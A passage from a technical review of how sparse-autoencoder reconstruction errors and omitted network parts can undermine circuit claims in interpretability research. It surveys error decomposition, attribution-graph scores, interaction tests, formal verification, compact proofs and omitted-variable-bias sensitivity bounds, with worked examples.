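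Engels and colleagues tried to separate the two cases. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest. They could predict about half of the error vector from the activation alone, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent across dictionaries. They give a headline figure of over 90 per cent for the error's squared length, with a range of 70 to 95 per cent.

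The reasoning behind the test is that a linear map can still read a feature the dictionary lacks from the activation, if that feature's direction is nearly at right angles to the others. Missing features should therefore end up in the linearly predictable part of the error. The rest of the error might have a different origin, and the journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes "introduced error" as part of the explanation.

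Several results fit this account. A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear part of one dictionary's error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part. Features learned from the nonlinear part also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same sparsity had less total error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Choosing the feature strengths with a slower, more accurate algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

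The constant nonlinear error is the best evidence of the four, because it suggests that adding features alone will not remove that part. The differences between the new dictionaries are small. A dictionary that explains 41 per cent of the nonlinear error captures a good deal of structure in it, so that part is not just noise. The linear part need not consist of missing features, since a dictionary that shrinks every activation by a tenth also makes a perfectly linear error. Engels and colleagues ruled out shrinkage as the main explanation, because the predicted error would then point in almost the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

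Adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to the network's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The amount of damage therefore does not show which kind of error caused it.

The Gemma group doubted that their errors were ordinary missing features. Verb agreement is very common, so they thought it strange that about a dozen dictionaries in successive layers would all miss the same features for it. They preferred the explanation that the network builds some features gradually over several layers, so no single layer's dictionary captures the unfinished versions. They tried to test this by training a dictionary on several layers, but too many of its features never became active. They had not split their errors into linear and nonlinear parts. Patching the two parts separately would be an obvious next experiment, since an effect confined to the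 linear part would be evidence for missing or unfinished features.

One member of the group also trained linear classifiers to detect simple facts, such as whether a statement about a city was true. At first, classifiers trained on the error were more accurate than those trained on the reconstruction or the full activation, which suggested that the errors contained an unusual amount of this information. With a better training method, that advantage disappeared and the full activation gave the best results.

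### Anthropic's local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues handle errors differently. Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs entirely with these features produces a "replacement model". With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They made the test fairly hard by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

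They also build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activations before each layer, and hold both fixed at those values in the replacement model. They then add the transcoder's error back as a constant at every layer and token.

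With the reconstruction errors added back, the local model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly. It would do so with any dictionary, even one with no useful features and very large errors.

When attention and rescaling are held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through features to the output. Error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues say "pop out of nowhere", have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because their values are constants.

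They use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of total influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features.

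In an invented graph, the output gets 0.9 of its input from one feature and 0.1 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.7 from the tokens and 0.3 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so it is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / 1.9, or about 0.81. The replacement score is lower because it excludes every path that has an error node anywhere along it.

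| Dictionary | Model and prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, one example prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, same prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, approximate overall figures | 0.95 | 0.8 |

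Draye and colleagues report the most recent figures, but for different models and prompts, so the table cannot show how much the method has improved. They note that training minimises reconstruction error only as a proxy for the replacement score. When they tried to optimise the replacement score directly, the results were unstable.

### Why high scores do not limit the error's effect

Errors can account for more than 5 per cent of the behaviour even when the completeness score is 0.95, because the score ignores signs. Suppose a node receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error. Features supply 95 per cent of the absolute input, but the error supplies half of the net input, which is only 2. Such opposing contributions are plausible in verb agreement, where some features promote the plural verb and others the singular.

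The scores also describe activity on one prompt, while a claim about P concerns the difference between two prompts. A large error that is the same for singular and plural subjects therefore lowers the scores without affecting the claim, while a small error that changes with the subject's number barely lowers them but could be a serious alternative explanation for the effect attributed to P.

The scores also apply to a particular graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph before interpreting it, and they can then count the discarded nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, but the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The simplified diagrams in their case studies are smaller still, and they chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain. A bound for a published circuit should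 use that circuit's score, because the unpruned graph's score will be too optimistic.

Averages can hide prompts on which the method fails. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so if an error changes which earlier token the model attends to, the graph has no edge for that influence and neither score measures it.

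Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by perturbing the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the first was ablated. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which connections matter most, but a tipping point depends on the sizes of effects as well as their order. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbations in the local model and the original, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement worsened considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes.

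One reason to expect such a gap is that the local model holds reconstruction errors constant. When P changes in the real network, later layers' activations change, and their reconstruction errors generally change too. The local model therefore leaves out any effect of P on the verb that passes through a later error. Marks and colleagues' graphs do allow edges into error nodes, and in the agreement circuit for Gemma-2-2B, two labelled features have very strong edges into the error at layer 24. A researcher has to intervene on P and the errors in the same experiment to find out how much of P's effect depends on errors like that one.

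## Bounds when the evidence is an intervention

An experiment that changes both P and the errors produces several numbers, and the conclusion can depend on which ones the researcher compares. The simplest summary is the unexplained share, 1 − F, the part of the network's performance that the circuit fails to keep. This share measures only the remainder's net effect, so it does not limit how much the remainder could matter.

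### Net and gross effects

Suppose the full network scores 4.0 logits above the fully ablated one, and the circuit alone scores 3.0 above it. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.) Faithfulness is then 0.75, and the rest of the network adds a net 1.0 logit. If effects simply add, that 1.0 could consist of one part that adds 2.5 and another that subtracts 1.5. The first part would then be 83 per cent as strong as the whole circuit, even though the unexplained share is only 25 per cent.

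On these prompts the circuit still supplies three quarters of the effect. But the positive and negative parts may not offset each other to the same degree on other prompts. If the negative part were inactive, the total would rise to 5.5 and the circuit's share would fall to 55 per cent. If the positive part were inactive, the total would fall to 1.5, half of what the circuit produces by itself.

In a post on how researchers evaluate circuits, Niels and Iván give an extreme case, a toy network in which one node performs the task perfectly and two others always output +1 and −1. A circuit containing only the first node scores as well as the full network, so 1 − F is zero. But removing one of the constant nodes from the full network reduces the network's score to zero.

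Gross effects depend on how the researcher divides up the remainder. Merging the two constant nodes into one makes their gross effect disappear. A researcher could also split a single error vector into two nearly opposite vectors and describe a net effect of 1.0 as +101 and −100. A gross effect is therefore meaningful only for parts that can change separately, such as the errors at two different layers.

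The researcher can patch each of those parts alone and report both its average effect and its largest effect on any single prompt. An average over prompts can also hide cancellation. For example, an error that adds 2.5 on half the prompts and subtracts 1.5 on the other half has an average effect of 0.5.

### A test with four conditions

Adding up separate effects assumes that the parts don't influence one another. A researcher can check this by running the circuit with its features on or off and its error on or off, in all four combinations. "On" means a part keeps its real value, and "off" means the researcher replaces it with its average. Everything outside the circuit stays off, so the score with both on is 3.6 rather than the full network's 4.0.

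| | Error off | Error on |
|---|---|---|
| Features off | 0 | 0.4 |
| Features on | 1.2 | 3.6 |

With the error off, turning on the features raises the score by 1.2. With the error on, it raises the score by 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

3.6 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0 = 2.0

The features carry 30 per cent of the effect if we measure them with the error off and 80 per cent if we measure them with the error on. The claim that they carry at least half of the effect, or at least 2.0 of the 4.0, therefore holds only when we measure them with the error on.

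Averaging the two readings gives the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint product among its contributors. The result is 2.2, or 55 per cent, which would make the claim true, but only because the rule assigns half of the interaction to each side. Reporting the tipping point is more informative. The features account for 1.2 without any of the interaction and the claim requires another 0.8, so it holds only if at least 40 per cent of the interaction is attributed to them.

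More data of the same kind would not settle how to divide the interaction, but we can avoid the question by making a more precise claim. The features produce 1.2 by themselves, so it is false that they can produce half of the full effect alone. However, it is true that the circuit would lose at least half of the full effect without its features, because it would lose 3.2. Marks and colleagues tested this second kind of claim when they removed a circuit's nodes and left the errors in place.

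Some of the interaction could also come from mixing real values with replaced ones, as in a patch that leaves the error frozen. An interaction that changes a lot when the researcher uses a different "off" value is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

### AND, OR and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe how parts of a network can combine as logic gates. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an additive gate, which they call an ADDER, each input contributes separately. They built all three from a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Its outputs are below, with the interaction calculated as before.

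| Gate | Neither head | Head 1 only | Head 2 only | Both heads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The interaction of +2.0 between the features and the error therefore looks like an AND gate on top of two smaller additive effects, but it is a net figure. An AND gate worth 3.0 and an OR gate worth 1.0 would together produce the same result.

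An experiment can detect different gates depending on whether it starts from the original prompt or an altered one. In *noising*, the researcher runs the network on the original prompt and corrupts one part at a time. In *denoising*, they run it on an altered prompt and restore one part at a time. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate because corrupting either one turns the gate off, while denoising misses them because restoring only one leaves it off. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate because restoring either one turns it on, but noising misses them because the uncorrupted input keeps the gate on. Both procedures find the inputs of an additive gate.

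According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits use noising. If such a method removes parts one by one and never puts them back, it keeps one input of each OR gate, and the search order determines which. Gradient-based methods estimate each part's effect with all the others still on, so they miss both inputs.

This is a problem for sensitivity analysis because the parts a noising method leaves out may include some that could replace the circuit. A researcher who ablates those parts one at a time in the intact network will see almost no effect and may conclude that the remainder is harmless.

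Chen and colleagues also looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small, using tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They classified a connection as AND if they found it only by noising, as OR if they found it only by denoising, and as additive if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For additive gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

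These results match the definitions, as does the finding that OR gates in the name task mostly joined components with the same function. But the experiment doesn't show how common each type of gate is, because the counts depended on the search method. A search that removed connections one by one found similar numbers of all three types, whereas a gradient-based method found far fewer OR connections. The classification also requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size, because additive connections are misclassified if one circuit is much larger.

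### Self-repair

Both inputs of an OR gate can be active in a normal run, whereas in self-repair a component takes over only after the researcher has disabled another one. Niels and Iván illustrate self-repair with a task that has two subtasks. Node A performs one, and node B₁ performs the other while inhibiting a backup, B₂. When the researcher ablates B₁, the inhibition stops and B₂ performs B₁'s subtask.

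The full network scores 1 with or without B₁. But if the circuit consists only of A and B₁, removing B₁ lowers its score from 1 to 0.5. The measured effect of B₁ is 0 in the full network and 0.5 in the circuit, even though B₁ performs the same computation on every ordinary run.

The right answer depends on the claim. Ablating B₁ while holding B₂ at its usual inhibited value measures what B₁ normally contributes, which is 0.5. Ablating B₁ and letting B₂ respond tests whether disabling B₁ would stop the behaviour, and gives 0. A tipping point calculated for one claim doesn't apply to the other. Researchers can distinguish self-repair from an OR gate by recording B₂'s output before and after the ablation, since the output changes only in self-repair.

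When a researcher ablates an error node, labelled features may compensate, as may have happened in the Gemma experiments. An error node may also compensate for an ablated feature, in which case the ablation understates what the feature normally does.

### Variance-based indices for interactions

Sobol indices, which divide up an output's variance, can summarise a four-condition test, but they can't bound the effect of an unmeasured cause. Suppose we turn the features and the error on or off independently, each with probability one half. The four outcomes, 0, 1.2, 0.4 and 3.6, have a variance of 1.95. The features account for 1.21 (62 per cent), the error for 0.49 (25 per cent) and the interaction for 0.25 (13 per cent).

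An interaction that can determine whether the claim is true thus accounts for only an eighth of the variance. The index correctly measures shares of variance, but the claim depends on differences in logits, and squaring makes small contributions look even smaller. So a researcher who reports a low interaction index should also report the four outcomes.

Sobol indices come in two main kinds. A first-order index measures only an input's effect by itself. A total index also includes all the interactions involving that input, so the difference between the two indices measures interaction. In the example, the total index for the features is (1.21 + 0.25) / 1.95, or 0.75.

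Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, adapted the total index to components of language models. For a component g, they compare the normal score Y with the score Y′ after an intervention on g:

ST(g) = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

The formula squares each change before averaging, so positive effects on some prompts can't cancel negative effects on others, although opposite effects within a single prompt can still cancel.

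The index was calculated both by replacing the component's output with zeros and by swapping in its output from a different prompt with a similar score. For factual questions in GPT-2 small, swapping the output of the first MLP gave an index 2.31 times as high as zeroing it. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. This MLP ranked first among 24 components by the swap index and ninth by zero ablation. A tipping point can therefore change greatly with the choice of "off" value, even when the component and the prompts stay the same.

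Guo, Du and Chen also traced how the effect of this swap reached the output. Holding later attention and MLP outputs at their normal values removed 82 per cent of the change in the output, measured by squared differences. They attributed 17 percentage points to attention alone and 57 to the MLPs alone, which leaves 8 that the two share. Even if all 8 were assigned to attention, the MLPs would still account for more of the change.

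These indices rely on an assumption that is doubtful for dictionaries. The Sobol decomposition requires inputs that vary independently, but a feature and a reconstruction error at the same place come from the same activation. Guo, Du and Chen derive a limit on the resulting distortion,

(16Bε + 3d) / v

where B bounds the size of the outputs, v is a lower limit on their variance, ε measures how imperfect the swap is, and d measures how far the activations depend on one another. With B = 5, v = 2 and d = 0, an ε of only 0.01 permits an error of 0.4 in an index that should lie between 0 and 1. The formula identifies the sources of error, but it will rarely give a tight bound.

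### A tolerance bound

A four-condition test uses only two values of the error. A claim about new sentences also needs a limit on what untested errors could do. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, moving the error from e to e′ changes the score m by at most L times the distance between them:

|m(e′) − m(e)| ≤ L‖e′ − e‖

L is a Lipschitz constant. If the score is M above the threshold at which the conclusion fails, the conclusion still holds under any change in the error smaller than M/L.

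With M = 2.0 and L = 0.05, the tolerance is 40 units. If the observed error has a norm (length) of 25, the tipping point is 1.6 times that norm. Deleting the error can lower m by at most 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so the conclusion still holds.

Replacing the error with one from another prompt can exceed the 40-unit tolerance, even though that tolerance is 1.6 times the error's norm. Two errors of norm 25 are about 35 units apart if they are at right angles, but 50 units apart if they point in opposite directions. A better check is to compare the tolerance with the distances between errors on real prompts.

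The bound is also weaker for a claim about P's effect, because that effect is the difference between the scores with P on and P off. In the worst case, the two scores move in opposite directions and the effect changes by up to 2L per unit. The tolerance for the same margin then falls to 20 units, which is less than the norm of the observed error. But if the effects of P and the error simply add, both scores move together and P's effect doesn't change. A researcher who can bound the interaction between P and the error directly will therefore get a much larger tolerance than one who bounds each score separately.

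Ablations give only a lower bound on L, because the score could change faster in a direction they didn't test. In the four-condition test, turning on the error while the features are on raises the score by 2.4. If that error has a norm of 25, L is at least 2.4 / 25 = 0.096 in that condition, and a margin of 2.0 would cover an error of at most about 21 units.

Taking L from the gradient of m with respect to the error can overstate how much error the conclusion can withstand. The length of the gradient is the steepest slope at the current activation, so it is accurate for very small changes. But many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold, and the slope changes whenever one of them switches on or off. Suppose the conclusion fails once m has fallen by 2, and m falls by 0.05 per unit of error for the first 10 units and by 0.2 per unit after that. The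 initial slope would put the failure at 40 units, but m loses 0.5 over the first 10 units and the remaining 1.5 over the next 7.5, so the conclusion fails after 17.5 units.

The toy OR gate is an even worse case. Switching off both heads removes its output, but when both are on, the gradient with respect to each head is zero, which implies an unlimited tolerance.

Multiplying the maximum slopes of all the layers gives a valid L, but usually one too large to be useful. For ten layers that each have a maximum slope of 2, L is 1,024, even if no real change grows by nearly that much.

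*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to crosscoders, dictionaries in which one set of features reconstructs the activations of several layers. If Kₗ is the steepest slope of layer l, the limit on the reconstruction error after that layer is

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where tₗ is the new error that arises when the layer acts on the reconstruction instead of the true activation. If every K is 2 and every layer adds 1 unit, the limit grows from 1 to 3 to 7, and reaches 1,023 after ten layers. The resulting bounds for a full model were vacuous, meaning that they ruled nothing out, although bounds within a single MLP layer were not.

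Part of tₗ comes from interactions between features, because a layer's response to several features together differs from the sum of its responses to each. The same study trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, adding a penalty on these interactions. The strongest feature's average share of the total feature input to a neuron rose from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Training a dictionary to tighten the bound can therefore reduce one source of error, but it doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

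### Verified circuits

Neural-network verification software can sometimes prove a bound for every input in a continuous range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to find circuits with two kinds of guarantee. An *input-robust* circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every small change to the given inputs, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. A *patching-robust* circuit stays within δ on the given inputs while the parts outside it take any combination of values that the network could produce on some input in the range.

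To prove input robustness, the method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. The verifier then searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network also runs on a second input, which supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds.

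Patching robustness comes close to the kind of bound a circuit claim needs. If every permitted setting of the remainder keeps the output within δ of the same value, switching between two settings can't move the output by more than 2δ. When the parts of the remainder can vary separately within the permitted range, the same limit applies to each part, so large opposite effects can't go unnoticed by cancelling out.

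The experiments compared verified circuits in four small vision models with circuits found by ordinary zero ablation, which took less than a second per circuit. The table shows how often the ordinary circuits were patching-robust and the average time needed to find a verified one.

| Task | Components | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46% | 90 minutes |
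| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 38% | 48 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 58% | 12 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 57% | 3 minutes |

Ordinary circuits did worse on input robustness, where between 10 and 47 per cent passed. This is good evidence that agreement on a few tested inputs is a poor predictor of agreement on nearby ones. The verified circuits were of similar size, so the guarantee didn't require much larger circuits.

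The guarantees are narrow, however. Each one covered about three images and small changes to them, and for the digits the circuit's output could differ from the network's by up to 2.0 logits. When Hadad and colleagues raised the allowed change to the digit images from 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel, the average input-robust circuit grew from about 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons. The larger circuit explains little because it is nearly the whole network.

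Exact verification is also NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows steeply with network size. Some checks on these small models exceeded the 45-second limit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models, and they tested no language models.

### Compact proofs

Verifiers examine a network's weights without needing to know what the weights do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation of the network to shorten a proof about its accuracy. Wherever the explanation left something out, they assumed the value that would hurt performance most. They call this *pessimal ablation*, in contrast to ordinary ablation, which substitutes an average.

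"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it. Their average accuracy, measured by running every possible input, was 99.92 per cent. Shorter proofs of a minimum accuracy relied more on this explanation of the networks and guaranteed a lower accuracy.

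| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the paths with simpler approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The networks were equally accurate in every row, so the losses come from possibilities the proofs couldn't rule out. In the matrix that determines attention, one simple pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the group approximated each of its component matrices and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless even though the explanation was nearly right.

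They call these "compounding structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. A worst-case bound on a dictionary's reconstruction errors may therefore reject a sound circuit. A successful proof rules out the remainder for the stated inputs, but a failed proof shows only that the researcher has not ruled it out.

Failure to prove a useful bound can still be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation guaranteed almost perfect accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, which the paper attributes to the explanation not fitting those networks. A proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. All the networks had the same design and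 task, so a circuit claim that holds for one trained network may need a separate check on another.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound an MLP's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every input. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates would give tighter bounds, but the researcher would have to defend an assumption about which errors are typical.

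## Bounds when the evidence is a regression

Even gradient estimates, the faster alternative to patching, need extra passes through the network for every prompt. Some researchers therefore record a network's activity on many prompts and use regression to infer which features affect which. Omitting part of the network from the regression can distort the estimates, just as omitting programmers' skill did, and the econometricians' formulas for omitted-variable bias apply directly.

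### Finding a circuit by regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, present a method called CircuitLasso. It predicts the strengths of a later layer's features, Z₂, from those of an earlier layer's features, Z₁, by choosing the table of coefficients A that minimises

‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The nonzero coefficients are the circuit's connections. Their direction is known because later layers cannot affect earlier ones.

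On 17 tasks with known circuits, the method got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 for a leading gradient-based method, and took 16 seconds per task instead of 49. This is good evidence that regression can find the outline of a circuit quickly. But these tests used the networks' own components as the units, so there was no reconstruction error for the regression to omit. When Yin and colleagues applied the method to dictionary features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. They regard this link as spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

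They acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately, since the residual stream and the reconstruction errors carry information that the regression omits. They argue that the map is still conservative, because the penalty removes weak connections whether they are real or come from something omitted. But an omitted variable can also produce a strong false connection, which the penalty does not remove.

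The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, whereas the formulas below assume ordinary least squares. A researcher should therefore refit the regression with only the selected features and no penalty, preferably on new prompts, because features that looked strong by chance would keep their inflated coefficients on the original prompts.

### The bias formula

Suppose we regress the verb score m on the strength of P and a set X of other labelled features, with one row per prompt. The short regression leaves out a variable U that the long regression includes:

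short: m = τₛP + βₛX + residual

long: m = τP + βX + γU + residual

Let P\*, U\* and m\* be what is left of P, U and m after subtracting their best linear predictions from X. The short coefficient is τₛ = cov(P\*, m\*) / var(P\*). By the long regression, m\* equals τP\* + γU\* plus a residual that is uncorrelated with P\*. Substituting this gives

τₛ = τ + γδ, where δ = cov(P\*, U\*) / var(P\*)

The bias is γδ, where γ is the change in m per unit of U and δ is the change in U that accompanies one unit of P. Statisticians call this Cochran's formula. The bias is zero if either factor is zero, which is why Furia and Torkar's simulation gave the right estimate when the omitted variable affected only the outcome.

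An unmeasured variable has no known units, so nobody can say whether a γ of 2 is large. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out the solution that Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020. They replaced γ and δ with two partial R² values. R²_D is the share of the variance of P\* that U explains. R²_Y is the share that U explains of the variance left in m after removing both X and P. If m° is that leftover part of m, then, ignoring signs,

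δ = R_D × sd(U\*) / sd(P\*)

γ = R_Y × sd(m°) / (sd(U\*) × √(1 − R²_D))

The factor √(1 − R²_D) appears because the long regression estimates γ from only the part of U that P doesn't predict. When we multiply the two lines, the standard deviation of U cancels:

|bias| = √(R²_Y R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × sd(m°) / sd(P\*)

To express this as a share of the estimate, let f² be the partial R² of P with m divided by one minus itself. The short coefficient has the size f × sd(m°) / sd(P\*), so

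relative bias = √(R²_Y R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) / f

Suppose P has a partial R² of 0.30 with m, so that f² = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 and f = 0.65. (All numbers without a named source in this section are illustrative.) An omitted direction with R²_Y = 0.20 and R²_D = 0.10 could then change the coefficient by √(0.20 × 0.10 / 0.90) / 0.65, or about 23 per cent. If the short coefficient is 0.875 logits per unit, the difference of 4 units in P between plural and singular prompts predicts a change of 3.5 in m. Allowing for the bias, the true change could be between 2.7 and 4.3. At 2.7, P would still carry 54 per cent of the total effect of 5.0, so the share claim still holds, but narrowly.

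The formula doesn't require the network to be linear because, as Freidling and Zhao (2023) point out in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, it follows from the definition of least squares. But it bounds only the gap between two regression coefficients, and in a nonlinear network even the long coefficient can differ from the effect of a patch. Omitted variables were only one of three terms in the gap that Guo, Li and Chen found between regressions and interventions.

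### The robustness value

To compute the robustness value, we assume that the omitted variable is equally strong on both sides, with R²_Y = R²_D = r, and find the r at which the relative bias is 1:

r / √(1 − r) = f

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives r² + f²r − f² = 0, and the positive solution is

RV = (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) / 2

For P this is (√(0.18 + 1.71) − 0.43) / 2, or about 0.47. To cancel the estimate, an omitted variable would have to explain 47 per cent of the remaining variance in each of P and m, or less of one and more of the other.

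The claim that P carries at least half of the effect needs a different robustness value. This claim fails when the estimate falls from 3.5 to 2.5, a relative bias of 29 per cent. Replacing f with 0.29f in the formula gives a robustness value of 0.17, so reporting 0.47 for this claim would greatly overstate its robustness.

In the extreme case, an omitted variable explains all the remaining variance in m, so R²_Y = 1. The relative bias then reaches 1 when R²_D equals the partial R² of P with m, which here is 0.30. An omitted variable that explains less than 30 per cent of the variance in P therefore cannot reverse the sign of P's coefficient, however strongly it affects the verb.

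### Nonlinear effects of the omitted variable

The partial R² values above count only straight-line relationships, but one part of a network can affect another through curves and thresholds. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, allow the omitted variable to act through any function g:

m = τP + g(X, U) + residual

They define R²_D and R²_Y by the best possible prediction instead of the best linear one. Leaving out U then causes two errors. It changes the predicted value of m for each prompt, and it changes how much weight each prompt gets in estimating τ, because that weight depends on how far P exceeds its prediction. The bias is the average product of these errors, so its size is

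|bias| = |ρ| × √(R²_Y R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

As before, S is the ratio of the standard deviation left in m to that left in P. The new factor ρ is the correlation between the two errors.

If ρ is zero, an omitted variable causes no bias, however strong it is. In their example, U has a standard normal distribution, the treatment is U² and the outcome is τU² + U, so U determines both exactly. But U and U² are uncorrelated, because each value of U² is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative U, so the short regression gives the right τ. The same could happen in a network if P responded to the size of the activation along some unlabelled direction while the verb depended on its sign.

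A researcher who can justify a limit of 0.5 on ρ can halve the 23 per cent bias to about 11 per cent. Without such a justification, the safe choice is ρ = 1.

Adding labelled features to X makes S smaller and tightens the bound if they help predict m, but features that only resemble P make S larger because they leave less variation in P. If such features remove three quarters of the variance in P and explain nothing about m, S doubles. Large dictionaries often contain many similar features, so adding every feature to the regression can make the bound much looser.

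### One prompt, many tokens

Suppose researchers record m at every token after the subject, and use the strength of P at the subject noun as the cause. Each prompt then supplies many rows of data, in which m varies but P does not. Only differences between prompts can bias the coefficient, but R²_Y also counts variation within prompts, which a prompt-level variable cannot explain. An R²_Y of 0.20 therefore represents a stronger omitted variable than an R²_D of 0.20, and the usual robustness value is too low.

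Strezhnev reanalysed a study of whether a county's exposure to rising sea levels affects its residents' support for climate measures. Only 32 per cent of the unexplained variance in support was between counties. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent. Dividing f² by 0.32 before computing the robustness value reproduces the corrected figure. If half of the unexplained variance in m is between prompts, the same correction raises the robustness value for P from 0.47 to 0.59.

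The correction doesn't apply when P's own value changes from token to token. Yin and colleagues avoid the clustering problem by averaging each feature over all the tokens in a prompt, which leaves one row per prompt. But the average strength of a plural feature doesn't show which noun was plural, and the verb in "The girls that the teacher sees" depends on that. Which noun was plural therefore becomes another omitted variable.

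### Controlling for a representation that loses information

Many uses of regression are only meant to show whether a connection exists, as in CircuitLasso. The bound by Thams and Lundborg suits this purpose because it concerns a correlation rather than the size of an effect. In their setting, the analyst should control for a whole text but controls for its embedding. If two quantities are truly unrelated given the text, the correlation that remains between them is

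|c| × √(R²₁ R²₂)

R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of each quantity's remaining variance that the full text would explain, and c is the correlation between the parts that the embedding misses. To apply this to a circuit, we would replace the text with the true activation and the embedding with the dictionary's features.

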